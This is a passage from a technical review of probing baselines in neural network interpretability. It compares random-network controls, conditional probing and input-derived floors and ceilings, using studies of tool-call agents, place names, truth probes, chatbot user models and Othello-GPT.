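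Changes unrelated to SynFlowNet's training could affect the score more than training did. A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden states converted each state into 1,024 latents. Probing these latents instead of the hidden states raised R² for drug-likeness by 0.033, over six times the effect of training SynFlowNet. The latents have four times as many dimensions as the hidden states, which by itself can help a linear probe.

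The original SynFlowNet checkpoint no longer exists. A S and colleagues could still make the comparison because the hidden states still exist and the untrained control needs only the architecture. However, they could not probe unfinished molecules or earlier layers, or test whether the network uses these properties, without training a new SynFlowNet, which would have different weights.

Some of the study's other results lack the untrained control. MLP probes for 40 structural motifs averaged an AUC of about 0.95, but nobody has run them on the untrained copy. The autoencoder produced latents that were active almost only for molecules with a particular halogen. Heap and colleagues found latents specific to single tokens in randomly initialised language models, so an autoencoder might well find latents specific to single halogens in an untrained SynFlowNet.

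### Links between an agent's tool calls

In the second study, the untrained copy performed well above chance but well below the trained model. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open language model, as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The model handles requests by calling software functions. For example, one call might look up a customer's ID, and a later call might use that ID to fetch an order. They tested whether a probe could identify from the hidden states which calls supplied information to which others.

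A pair of calls counted as linked if at least four consecutive characters from the first call's output reappeared in the second call's inputs. Of the 1,129 pairs, which came from 105 conversations, 286 were linked. For each call, Sun and Kazakov took the hidden states at the token just after it and averaged them over seven layers. The probe's input was the two calls' averages joined end to end, 10,240 numbers in all. They tested the probe on each conversation after training it on the other 104.

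| Input to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained model's hidden states | 0.869 |
| Random copy's hidden states | 0.755 |
| Position of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Trained model's hidden states and position | 0.869 |
| Random copy's hidden states and position | 0.738 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |

With shuffled labels, the average AUC was 0.491, and the highest of 500 shuffles reached 0.565. The random copy's 0.755 is therefore a real signal, but the position predictor scored 0.792 without using a network. It used only five numbers: the place of each call in the sequence, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and the second call's place as a fraction of that total. These numbers were predictive because the conversations follow a routine in which the agent finds the customer, fetches the order, and then changes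 or cancels it.

### How random weights encode position

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so position has to enter the hidden state later. In the random copy, a probe on the embedding layer alone scored 0.533, close to chance. Sun and Kazakov attribute the higher score from deeper layers to RoPE (rotary position embedding), Qwen3's method of encoding position. Before comparing a query q at position m with a key k at position n, the model rotates each by angles proportional to its position. If R_m stands for the rotation at position m, then

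(R_m q)·(R_n k) = q·(R_{n−m} k),

so the match score depends on the distance between the tokens. The architecture fixes the rotations in advance, so they work in the same way whatever the weights are. In a random model, the weight that attention gives each earlier token therefore varies with distance, and the output depends on where the token stands in the sequence.

RoPE is probably not the only source of the signal. Chi and colleagues read position from an untrained transformer with no position encoding. Like their model, Qwen3 lets tokens attend only to earlier ones, so its random copy should show the same effect. Removing the rotations from the random copy would show how much each source contributes, but Sun and Kazakov do not report that experiment.

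The random copy scores lower than the five position numbers, as would be expected if its signal is mainly a blurred form of position. Position is therefore a stricter baseline than the random copy. The trained model's gain is 0.114 over the random copy's hidden states but only 0.077 over position.

### Conditional probing

Sun and Kazakov wanted to know what the hidden states add to position. They used conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed to measure what a hidden state adds to a word's embedding. The procedure has four steps:

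1. Choose a baseline B, such as the five position numbers.
2. Train a probe on B, with a constant such as zero in place of the hidden state h.
3. Train the same kind of probe on B and h together.
4. Subtract the first probe's score from the second's.

The result is

conditional gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the score on held-out data. Simply subtracting the score of a probe on B alone from that of a probe on h alone penalises the hidden state for lacking information that the baseline already supplies. Suppose that 90 of 100 words have their usual part of speech and 10 do not. A baseline that knows only the word gets the 90 right. A hidden state that identifies the 10 exceptions and their tags, but holds no information about the other words, gets 10 right. Leaving lucky guesses aside, simple subtraction gives −80 points, although the two together could label every word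 correctly. The conditional gain is +10 points.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. Usable information about coarse parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first LSTM layer to 0.16 in the second when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured conditionally. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word vectors could supply. This supports Hewitt and Liang's view that differences in word identity distort comparisons between ELMo's layers. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond the word embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested.

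For the tool calls, the trained model's hidden states added 0.0775 to the AUC of position alone, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.127. The random copy's hidden states changed it by −0.053, with an interval from −0.101 to −0.007. Sun and Kazakov subtract the second figure from the first and attribute the resulting gap of 0.131 to training.

The paper gives no interval for the 0.131 gap. If the errors in the two contributions were independent, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.20. The intervals reported for the two contributions come from resampling conversations. They do not overlap, so the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the gap, but they do not measure how much the results would change with another draw of random weights.

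### A negative contribution

The −0.053 reflects the difficulty of fitting the probe and cannot mean that random hidden states contain negative information. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the quantity they want to estimate cannot be negative, because the best possible probe, measured by its cross-entropy, can always give unhelpful inputs a weight of zero. A probe with 10,245 inputs that is fitted to about 1,100 pairs can fit noise in the unhelpful inputs instead, which makes its predictions worse.

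The probe's penalty on large weights probably made this worse. To rely mainly on position, the probe must give five inputs large weights, which the penalty discourages. It can instead fit the training pairs with tiny weights spread over thousands of noisy inputs. This would explain why adding position to the random copy's hidden states lowered the AUC from 0.755 to 0.738, even though position alone scores 0.792.

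The gap of 0.131 is therefore hard to interpret as the effect of training "controlled for position". Controlling for a shared confound should usually shrink the difference between two networks, but here the difference grew from 0.114 to 0.131. The gain of 0.0775 over position alone is the safer measure of what the trained hidden states add to position. Exempting the five position inputs from the penalty would make the comparison with the random copy fairer.

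Part of the 0.0775 gain over position comes from the wording of the calls. The gain over the last predictor in the table, which uses position, tool names and overlapping text, is 0.039. That is about half as large, but its interval, 0.012 to 0.063, is still above zero.

Sun and Kazakov also tried an MLP probe with hidden layers of 1,024 and 256 units. It reached 0.866, slightly below the linear probe's 0.869. This fits their claim that the links are linearly readable, but it is a weak test because the MLP had about 10.7 million weights and only 1,129 labelled pairs. They report no MLP score for the random copy, so the MLP's baseline is unknown.

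### Position in other tasks

The strength of the position baseline depends on how links are defined. As a check, Sun and Kazakov counted a link only when an ID returned by one call went into an ID field of another. Under these stricter labels, position alone fell to 0.658 and the hidden states reached 0.947, so their gain over position rose to 0.289. Chance overlaps in text had apparently made the original labels easier to guess from position and harder to read from the hidden states. The paper gives 286 links under the original labels in one place and 414 in another, which needs clarifying.

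How well position alone predicts links between calls also varies between benchmarks. Sun and Kazakov probed for indirect links, where one call supplies another through calls in between. On ToolHop, position alone scored 0.805 and the hidden states added 0.161. On ComplexFuncBench, the figures were 0.872 and 0.060. On TaskBench, where the model plans all its calls at once, position scored 0.891 and the hidden states added nothing detectable. The high baselines don't fully explain this pattern, because the normalised gain is also larger on ToolHop (0.83) than on ComplexFuncBench (0.47). Sun and Kazakov treat the trend as descriptive, since it rests on four benchmarks. They ran no random copies on the other benchmarks.

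On the trained model's embedding layer, the probe had an AUC of 0.205, far below chance, which Sun and Kazakov read as 0.795 with the sign reversed. But reversing the sign after seeing the test labels uses information the probe did not have. Testing on left-out conversations can also produce scores below 0.5 when there is little or no real signal. If the left-out conversation contains unusually many links, the others contain fewer, which can bias the probe in the wrong direction.

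The study supports the claim that training made links between tool calls easier for a probe to read, but it doesn't show that Qwen3 uses those links. When Sun and Kazakov replaced hidden states with ones from another conversation, the probe's later readings shifted, but the model's next tool call never moved towards the one in that conversation.

### Semantic roles

In the third study, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained part of the "untrained" network. They asked whether a language model learns semantic roles from predicting text or needs to be taught them afterwards. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "The chef burned the rice on Sunday", the chef is the agent, the rice is the thing affected, and Sunday is the time.

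Griffiths and Musolesi trained four GPT-style models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each model then received a question, such as "Who burned something?", followed by a sentence, and had to mark where the answer starts and ends in that sentence. The output head scored every token with two linear functions of its hidden state, one for the start and one for the end. They measured the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

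In the main comparison, they froze the transformer blocks and trained the output head and the token embeddings on the question-answering task. The random baseline had the same trainable parts but randomly initialised blocks. In a stricter comparison, they also froze the embeddings, except for the token that separates the question from the sentence. The table shows mean F1 over five seeds.

| Weights in blocks | Embeddings trained: random blocks | Pretrained blocks | Whole model fine-tuned | Normalised gain | Embeddings frozen: random blocks | Pretrained blocks |
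|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 | 28.0 | 31.6 |

The normalised gain uses the random baseline as the floor and the fully fine-tuned model as the ceiling. It falls from 0.60 to 0.47 as the models grow, although the raw gain rises from about 12 to 19 points, because fine-tuning helps larger models more and so widens the gap between floor and ceiling. If the largest model's fine-tuned score of 65.8 were the ceiling for all four models, the normalised gain would rise from 0.29 to 0.47. The trend with size therefore depends on whether each model is compared with its own fine-tuned score or with a fixed standard.

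### What the embeddings contributed

Griffiths and Musolesi call the main comparison a linear probe, but it also trains the embeddings, which changes every hidden state above them. In the smallest model, the embeddings hold about 4 million weights, ten times as many as the frozen blocks. They say they train the embeddings because the separator was never used as one during pretraining, so the model could not otherwise tell the question from the sentence. The stricter comparison solves this by training only the separator's embedding.

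With the other embeddings frozen, the gain disappeared in the two smaller models. The gain was 2.7 points in the third model (p = 0.004) and 3.6 in the largest (p = 0.002). The smaller models may still encode some information about roles, because a single trainable token gives them little opportunity to adapt to the question format.

At the largest size, the random baseline scored 26.1 F1 with trainable embeddings and 28.0 with frozen ones. In the pretrained model, training the embeddings raised F1 from 31.6 to 44.7. Since trainable embeddings did not help the random baseline, the large gain in the main comparison does not show that the embeddings learned the task by themselves. The pretrained blocks evidently contained computations that the adjusted embeddings could use, and the random blocks did not. With trainable embeddings, the pretrained model's lead of almost 19 points is evidence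 that pretraining made the blocks a better basis for learning the task. Its 3.6-point lead with frozen embeddings is more relevant to the narrower claim that the existing hidden states make roles easier to read.

Part of the larger gain may also come from the models' different initial embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi describe the baseline as a randomly initialised model, so its embeddings presumably began at random values, while the pretrained model's embeddings already encoded a good deal about each word. A third condition that trains a model with pretrained embeddings and random blocks would separate the two effects.

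The random scores stay between 24 and 28 across a more than hundredfold range of block sizes. This suggests the random models may rely on a simple strategy, such as marking a span of typical length at a typical place. An input floor based on that strategy would test this. Griffiths and Musolesi also trained probes on single layers without any adaptation and obtained F1 scores of 10 to 26. They take this to confirm that pretraining encodes roles, but without the same probes on a random copy, the scores don't show how much pretraining contributed.

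### How much random blocks can do

Trained embeddings can make a random transformer far more capable than a standard random-initialisation baseline. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the random blocks of two-layer transformers and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The table shows median test accuracy (%) over ten random initialisations.

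| Task | Width 1,024: output layer only | Width 1,024: embeddings and output layer | Width 16: embeddings and output layer | Width 1,024: everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 0.4 | 100 | 1.3 | 100 |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 17.7 | 100 | 7.5 | 100 |
| Adding 10-digit numbers | 27.3 | 100 | 26.6 | 100 |
| Judging whether parentheses balance | 92.3 | 100 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

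Training only the output layer amounts to fitting a linear probe to the last layer of a fully random network. On modular addition, this gives chance accuracy, but training the embeddings as well raises it to 100% with the same random blocks in between. A wide random transformer computes many different functions, depending on where its inputs lie in the embedding space. Training can move the embeddings to a region where the blocks already compute something useful. For modular addition, the learned embeddings of the numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks, so adding two numbers can work like adding two angles.

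This method works best when the task needs only a few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Random blocks are also poor at storing arbitrary facts. In a test of memorising 262,144 unrelated associations, a fully trained transformer of width 128 learned 80.5%, while a random one with trained embeddings learned 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 had a prediction loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models, but its text was still mostly grammatical.

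In theory, even the embeddings can stay random. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a value by averaging the values of known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new one. The prompt has to be built for this purpose, so we can't use the theorem to predict how well a probe will do on a random network given ordinary text.

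A baseline with trained embeddings is therefore hard to beat, and on some tasks it may be too hard. If Griffiths and Musolesi had probed for modular addition in wide models, their random baseline could have reached 100%, making a gain from pretraining impossible to detect even if pretraining had taught the model to add. On semantic roles the baseline stayed below 27, so random blocks with trainable embeddings did not come close to solving the task.

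## Floors computed from the input instead of a random network

In the tool-call study, the position of the two calls, a simple description of the input, set a higher floor than a random copy of the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds a general method on such descriptions. The method places each probe score between a floor, which is what a chosen part or summary of the input predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the whole input could predict. Garg re-scores several well-known probing results from language models and finds that some barely exceed their floors.

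### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The method starts with three choices. T is the property to predict, I is the full information the network received, and O is restricted information, meaning a part or a simple description of I. To ask whether a network knows more about a place than its spelling reveals, for example, T would be the coordinates, I the name, and O a count of the letter sequences in the name. The floor and the ceiling are

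floor: ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling: ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T) measures how much the property varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] how much it still varies, on average, among inputs with the same O. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible predictor that sees only O, and the ceiling is the same for a predictor that sees everything. The gap between them is the headroom, Δ = ρ_I² − ρ_O². If a probe on the hidden state H scores R_H², the share of the headroom it recovers is

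U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / (ρ_I² − ρ_O²).

This has the same form as the normalised gain, with the input floor in place of the random network's score. For categorical properties, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

Any network, trained or random, computes its hidden states from I, so no probe on them can score above the ceiling. But a probe can score below the floor, because the network may discard information that O contains. A score at or below the floor gives no evidence that the hidden state contains information about T beyond what O contains.

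Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose that T depends on O and on a hidden quantity Z, and that the rest of the input, X, gives evidence about Z. In an invented example, T = O + aZ and X is Z plus random noise of variance s². If O and Z are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise is normal too, then

floor = 1 / (1 + a²), headroom = a² / [(1 + a²)(1 + s²)].

| a | s² | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
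|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

With a = 0.2, the target hardly depends on Z, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. The floor rises almost to the ceiling, and a probe could score 0.96 without using any information about Z. With s² = 19, the target depends heavily on Z, but the evidence is too noisy to infer Z well, which is weak identification. The ceiling drops almost to the floor, so 0.24 would be the best possible score.

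Garg proves a general limit on the headroom for each case:

Δ ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

Δ ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)).

L(O) is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z, M is the most that Z can change T, and MI is the mutual information between X and Z given O. If L(O) or MI shrinks to zero while the other terms stay fixed, the headroom also shrinks to zero.

### A test with known answers

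A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of the same effect. Garg generated artificial meta-analyses of 32 studies each and trained small transformers to predict the overall effect μ. Each study i supplies an estimate x_i and a sampling variance σ_i², which is larger for smaller studies. The true effect also differs from study to study, with a variance τ² that the network never sees. The estimates therefore scatter around μ with variance σ_i² + τ², and a study should receive the weight

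w_i = 1 / (σ_i² + τ²).

To weight the studies well, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg probed for log S₁, where S₁ is the sum of the weights and measures how precise the studies are as a group. O contained only the sampling variances, while I contained both the variances and the estimates. Because Garg knew the rules that generated the data, numerical integration could give the exact floor and ceiling.

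Garg then tested the same networks on noisier studies, where the typical share of variance due to sampling was 0.71 instead of 0.31. The table gives results for the largest network (about 794,000 weights), averaged over five training runs.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

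Garg concludes that the raw scores fell because the data lost information, not because the network's representation got worse. The evidence is that the probe still recovers a similar share of the information that is left. Both mechanisms reduced the headroom, but weak identification accounted for most of the reduction, because the ceiling fell by 0.36 while the floor rose by only 0.08. Raw scores for probes of τ² itself also fell, from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share recovered barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85.

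Conditional probing, which measures how much the hidden state adds to a baseline, would have suggested the opposite. With linear probes and the sampling variances as the baseline, the gain fell by almost half, from 0.58 to 0.31. The gain alone doesn't show whether the representation is worse or the data less informative, because it has no ceiling. The headroom for linear predictors also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 on both datasets.

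The figures of 0.95 and 0.78 describe the same networks on the original data. They differ mainly because the best linear predictor from the full input reached only 0.63, below the exact ceiling of 0.82. Using 0.63 as the estimated ceiling makes the share recovered look too high.

Garg's conclusion is about what a probe can read, not how well the network performs its task. The largest network's squared error rose twelvefold on the shifted data, while the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ² rose only about sixfold, judging by Garg's figures. The network's error was within about 3% of this estimator's on the original data but about twice as large on the shifted data. Garg did not calculate the lowest error an estimator could achieve without knowing τ², so part of the difference may come from the network handling unfamiliar data badly.

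In the meta-analysis, the ceiling affected the result more than the floor did, but in other data the floor can matter more. Garg also probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's activity could be measured across cells. The floor used only sequencing depth, roughly how many molecules the laboratory counted per cell. On one dataset, the probe scored 0.81 and the floor was 0.60. On another, the probe scored 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. The probe recovered nearly the same share in both, 57% and 52%.

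### Place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Meta's open Llama-2 language models and trained ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the last token. They interpreted the high scores as evidence that the models had learned rich representations of space.

A place's name can reveal its location even if the model has no representation of location. Some entries in the United States dataset include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". To measure how much the names reveal, Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name. Garg then trained a ridge regression, boosted decision trees and an MLP on the counts, and used whichever did best on validation data.

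| Places | Spelling floor | Published R²: 7B | 70B | Share recovered: 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

The claim holds for the world and the United States, where spelling explains a good deal but the probes recover most of what remains. It does not hold for New York City, where the 70-billion-parameter model's score lies within the floor's 95% interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the 7-billion-parameter model's score lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model had its biggest relative lead on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that the larger model could instead be making better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

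An experiment in the original paper also gives reason for caution about New York. Gurnee and Tegmark left one borough out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, only slightly better than guessing. On the world dataset, leaving out a country raised it from 0.07 to 0.16.

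Beating the spelling floor doesn't prove that a network has learned coordinates either. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could succeed if the hidden state recorded only each place's country. The probe would learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country. The fact that Lyon is in France goes beyond what the spelling shows, but it isn't a coordinate. When they left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to get its direction right but not its exact position, which they call weak evidence for learned coordinates. A floor computed from country labels would test more directly whether country information alone explains the probe's accuracy.

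Garg also re-scored their probes for dates. With the 70B model, the share recovered was 0.86 for the release dates of songs, films and books, 0.58 for the deaths of historical figures and 0.54 for news headlines.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models have a linear direction separating true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one set of statements often works on another. Garg computed a floor for these results from sequences of words and characters, without a language model. The floor was near the chance level of 0.50 on most of the eleven datasets, but it was 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. These labels are easy to guess from the wording, since a statement beginning "Ninety-five is larger than" is likely to be true whatever follows. A probe trained and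 tested on either of these datasets therefore shows little about truth.

Transfer to a different dataset is a better test, because clues in the wording usually don't carry over. In the next table, each floor comes from a wording predictor that Garg trained and tested on the same datasets as the probe.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | Published accuracy: 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
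| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two results are strong evidence that the hidden states contain information about truth that the wording cannot provide. In the other two, the floor is below chance because the clues reverse. High numbers at the start make "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false, so a predictor that learned this clue from one kind of statement gets every answer wrong on the other. In such cases, Garg compares the accuracies directly instead of calculating a share.

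The reversed cases also show that probes can learn a property other than truth from hidden states. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 suggests that it learned something like "the first number is larger" instead of "the statement is true". In both successful transfers, the training data included statements and their opposites, which makes such shortcuts useless.

### What a chatbot knows about its user

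Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, reported that a chatbot has an internal "user model" containing the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They built a dashboard to display it during a conversation. To train the probes, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with assigned attributes. Their "reading" probes used the hidden state after a prompt asking the chatbot about the user, and their "control" probes, for steering the chatbot, used the hidden state at the end of the user's message.

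| Attribute | Chance | Wording floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes are within the floor's 95% interval, and all four control probes score below the floor. The share recovered is not very useful because the headroom is at most 0.08. For education, a reading probe only one point below the floor has a share of −0.24.

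The clues come from what the simulated users write, since a predictor given only their turns reaches an accuracy between 0.91 and 0.98. Some of these clues reflect the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the predictor on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat conversations, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

These floors don't show that the chatbot lacks a user model. When a role-played student mentions homework in every message, age is easy to read from both the text and the hidden state, so high probe accuracy could come from a user model or from the wording alone. Testing for a user model by probing would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Chen and colleagues also report that changing the user model through the dashboard changes the chatbot's behaviour. A high input floor doesn't undermine that evidence, which is about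 whether the chatbot uses the user model.

### When the two floors disagree

An input floor requires only the inputs, the labels and the train-test split, so researchers can compute one for a model that is closed or no longer exists. They also know exactly which information the floor uses, and can choose a predictor that suits that information, such as boosted trees on thousands of letter sequences.

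A random network shows what the architecture passes on without training, much of which a researcher might not think to include in O. Its hidden states also have the same number of dimensions as the trained network's, so the same probe can read both.

The two floors differ widely for the world places. Garg's spelling floor is 0.61, while the random copies of Pythia-160m in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* had an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer. A trained network that scored 0.50 would beat the random copies but not the spelling floor, so its score would not show that it had learned more about geography than can be predicted from the spelling of the names. This may well be true of Pythia itself, which scored only slightly higher than its random copies. The two floors are only roughly comparable, because the studies split the data differently and the spelling predictor did not have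 to be linear.

A random network can also be a harder baseline to beat than a floor computed from the input. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed Google's Gemma 3 1B for the overall sentiment of phrases such as "not wonderful" and "not terrible". The label depends on the adjective and the negation together, so a linear predictor based on which tokens occur scored at chance. The probe was also at chance at the embeddings (0.50), but reached 1.00 by layer 8.

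Random blocks on top of the trained embeddings might beat chance on this task. Once attention had mixed "not" with the adjective, random nonlinear units could make the combination linearly readable, as in the earlier example of two facts that agree or differ. Leung did not test a random copy, so we don't know how much of the rise depends on training. The first three layers scored 0.59, 0.64 and 0.56. These scores are hard to distinguish from chance with only 64 test prompts.

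Garg's meta-analysis has the same gap. Its floor uses none of the study estimates, so even an untrained network could beat it by passing the estimates on. Some of Garg's probes are MLPs and boosted trees, which could compute the scatter of the estimates on their own. A linear probe did almost as well, with an R² of 0.60 compared with 0.64, but random nonlinear features may also make the scatter linearly readable. Garg saved the untrained networks but did not use them as a second floor. The share of 0.78 therefore measures how much of the available information a probe can read, not how much training contributed.

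### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

The formal definition of the floor does not work for the place names. The letter sequences in a name almost always identify it, so an ideal predictor with unlimited examples could recover the name and look up its location. The floor would then equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom. Garg acknowledges that O contains essentially the same information as the input here, and treats the floor as what a predictor can learn from the probe's own training examples. This floor would probably rise with more examples. The comparison is therefore about how easily the information can be extracted, as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about hidden states.

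Another choice is whether to include pretrained word embeddings in O. In a simpler experiment, Leung probed for the sentiment of plain adjectives, testing on adjectives absent from the probe's training data. Accuracy was already 1.00 at Gemma's embeddings, because "glorious" has a similar embedding to "wonderful". A predictor based only on which words occurred would have scored at chance. As with random networks, the choice depends on whether the question concerns pretraining as a whole or only the later layers.

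Garg recommends fixing O before looking at the probe scores and reporting a series of increasingly detailed descriptions, so that such choices are visible. In a test with molecules, the floor for one orbital energy rose only from 0.46 to 0.50 as O grew from the chemical elements to a range of physical properties, and the share recovered stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. For the re-scored Othello probes, the floor rose from 0.62 to 0.80, which changed the conclusion about one of them.

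The ceiling is harder to estimate for language models, because locating a city from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive share, while setting the floor too low raises the share. On world places, a ceiling of 0.95 would increase the 7B model's share from 0.70 to 0.80. If a better spelling predictor raised the floor to 0.70, the share would drop to 0.60.

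Setting the ceiling to 1 also removes the method's main advantage in the meta-analysis. With that ceiling, the share recovered there would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.34, and the representation would again have appeared to get worse. The lower shares for New York therefore can't show that Llama-2 represents the city less well than the world, since names such as "City Hall" may contain less information about location. The shares still show that the published scores are no better than scores from spelling, because that comparison doesn't involve the ceiling.

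Garg is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and the validation is limited. Garg tested the method on two simulated tasks, the meta-analysis and a model of gene counts, and the estimated floors and ceilings came close to the exact ones. The conditions were favourable because Garg gave the predictors standard statistical estimates of the hidden quantity as inputs, and no such estimates exist for the truth of a statement or the age of a user. For the places, truth and user attributes, Garg took the probe scores from the original papers and re-ran only one, the 7B model on New York, getting 0.218 against the published 0.219. Coding agents helped write and debug the analysis, and Garg reports checking their output. Other researchers can recompute the spelling and wording floors from the released data without running a language model.

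## Othello and chess networks: linear and MLP probes on the same board

The moves of a board game determine the position exactly, so every label is correct and the highest attainable probe score is 100%, whereas nobody knows the highest attainable score for Garg's place names. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves and probed it for the board. A linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a randomly initialised copy, while an MLP probe on the trained network was right about 98% of the time. Later work traced the gap between the two probes to the way Li and colleagues had labelled the squares.

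### Why the board has to be computed

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and 512-dimensional hidden states. It is trained to predict a legal next move from the list of squares played so far, with one token per move. The input includes neither the rules nor which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its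 error rate was still only 0.02%.

Each token gives the square played, but not the disc's colour or which discs the move flips. Suppose black opens at C5 (row C, column 5). This traps the white disc on D5, which turns black. If white replies at C6, D5 is now trapped diagonally between C6 and the white disc on E4, so it turns white again. D5 has changed colour twice, although neither token refers to it. To determine a disc's colour, a network has to work out the effects of all the moves that could have flipped it. It is much easier to determine whether a square is empty. Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the tokens, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared.

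### One board, two kinds of probe

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the percentage of labels the probes got wrong on held-out data, for the trained network and for a randomly initialised one.

| Layer | Linear: random | Linear: trained | MLP: random | MLP: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
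| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so even the random network's activations carry a good deal of information about the board. At the best layer of each network, the trained network's gain over the random-initialisation floor is 6.3 points with a linear probe (a normalised gain of 0.24) and 23.7 points with an MLP (0.93).

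A predictor that identified every empty square correctly but assigned each disc a colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The best linear probe's error rate is only 3 percentage points lower, so the probe may have learned very little about colour.

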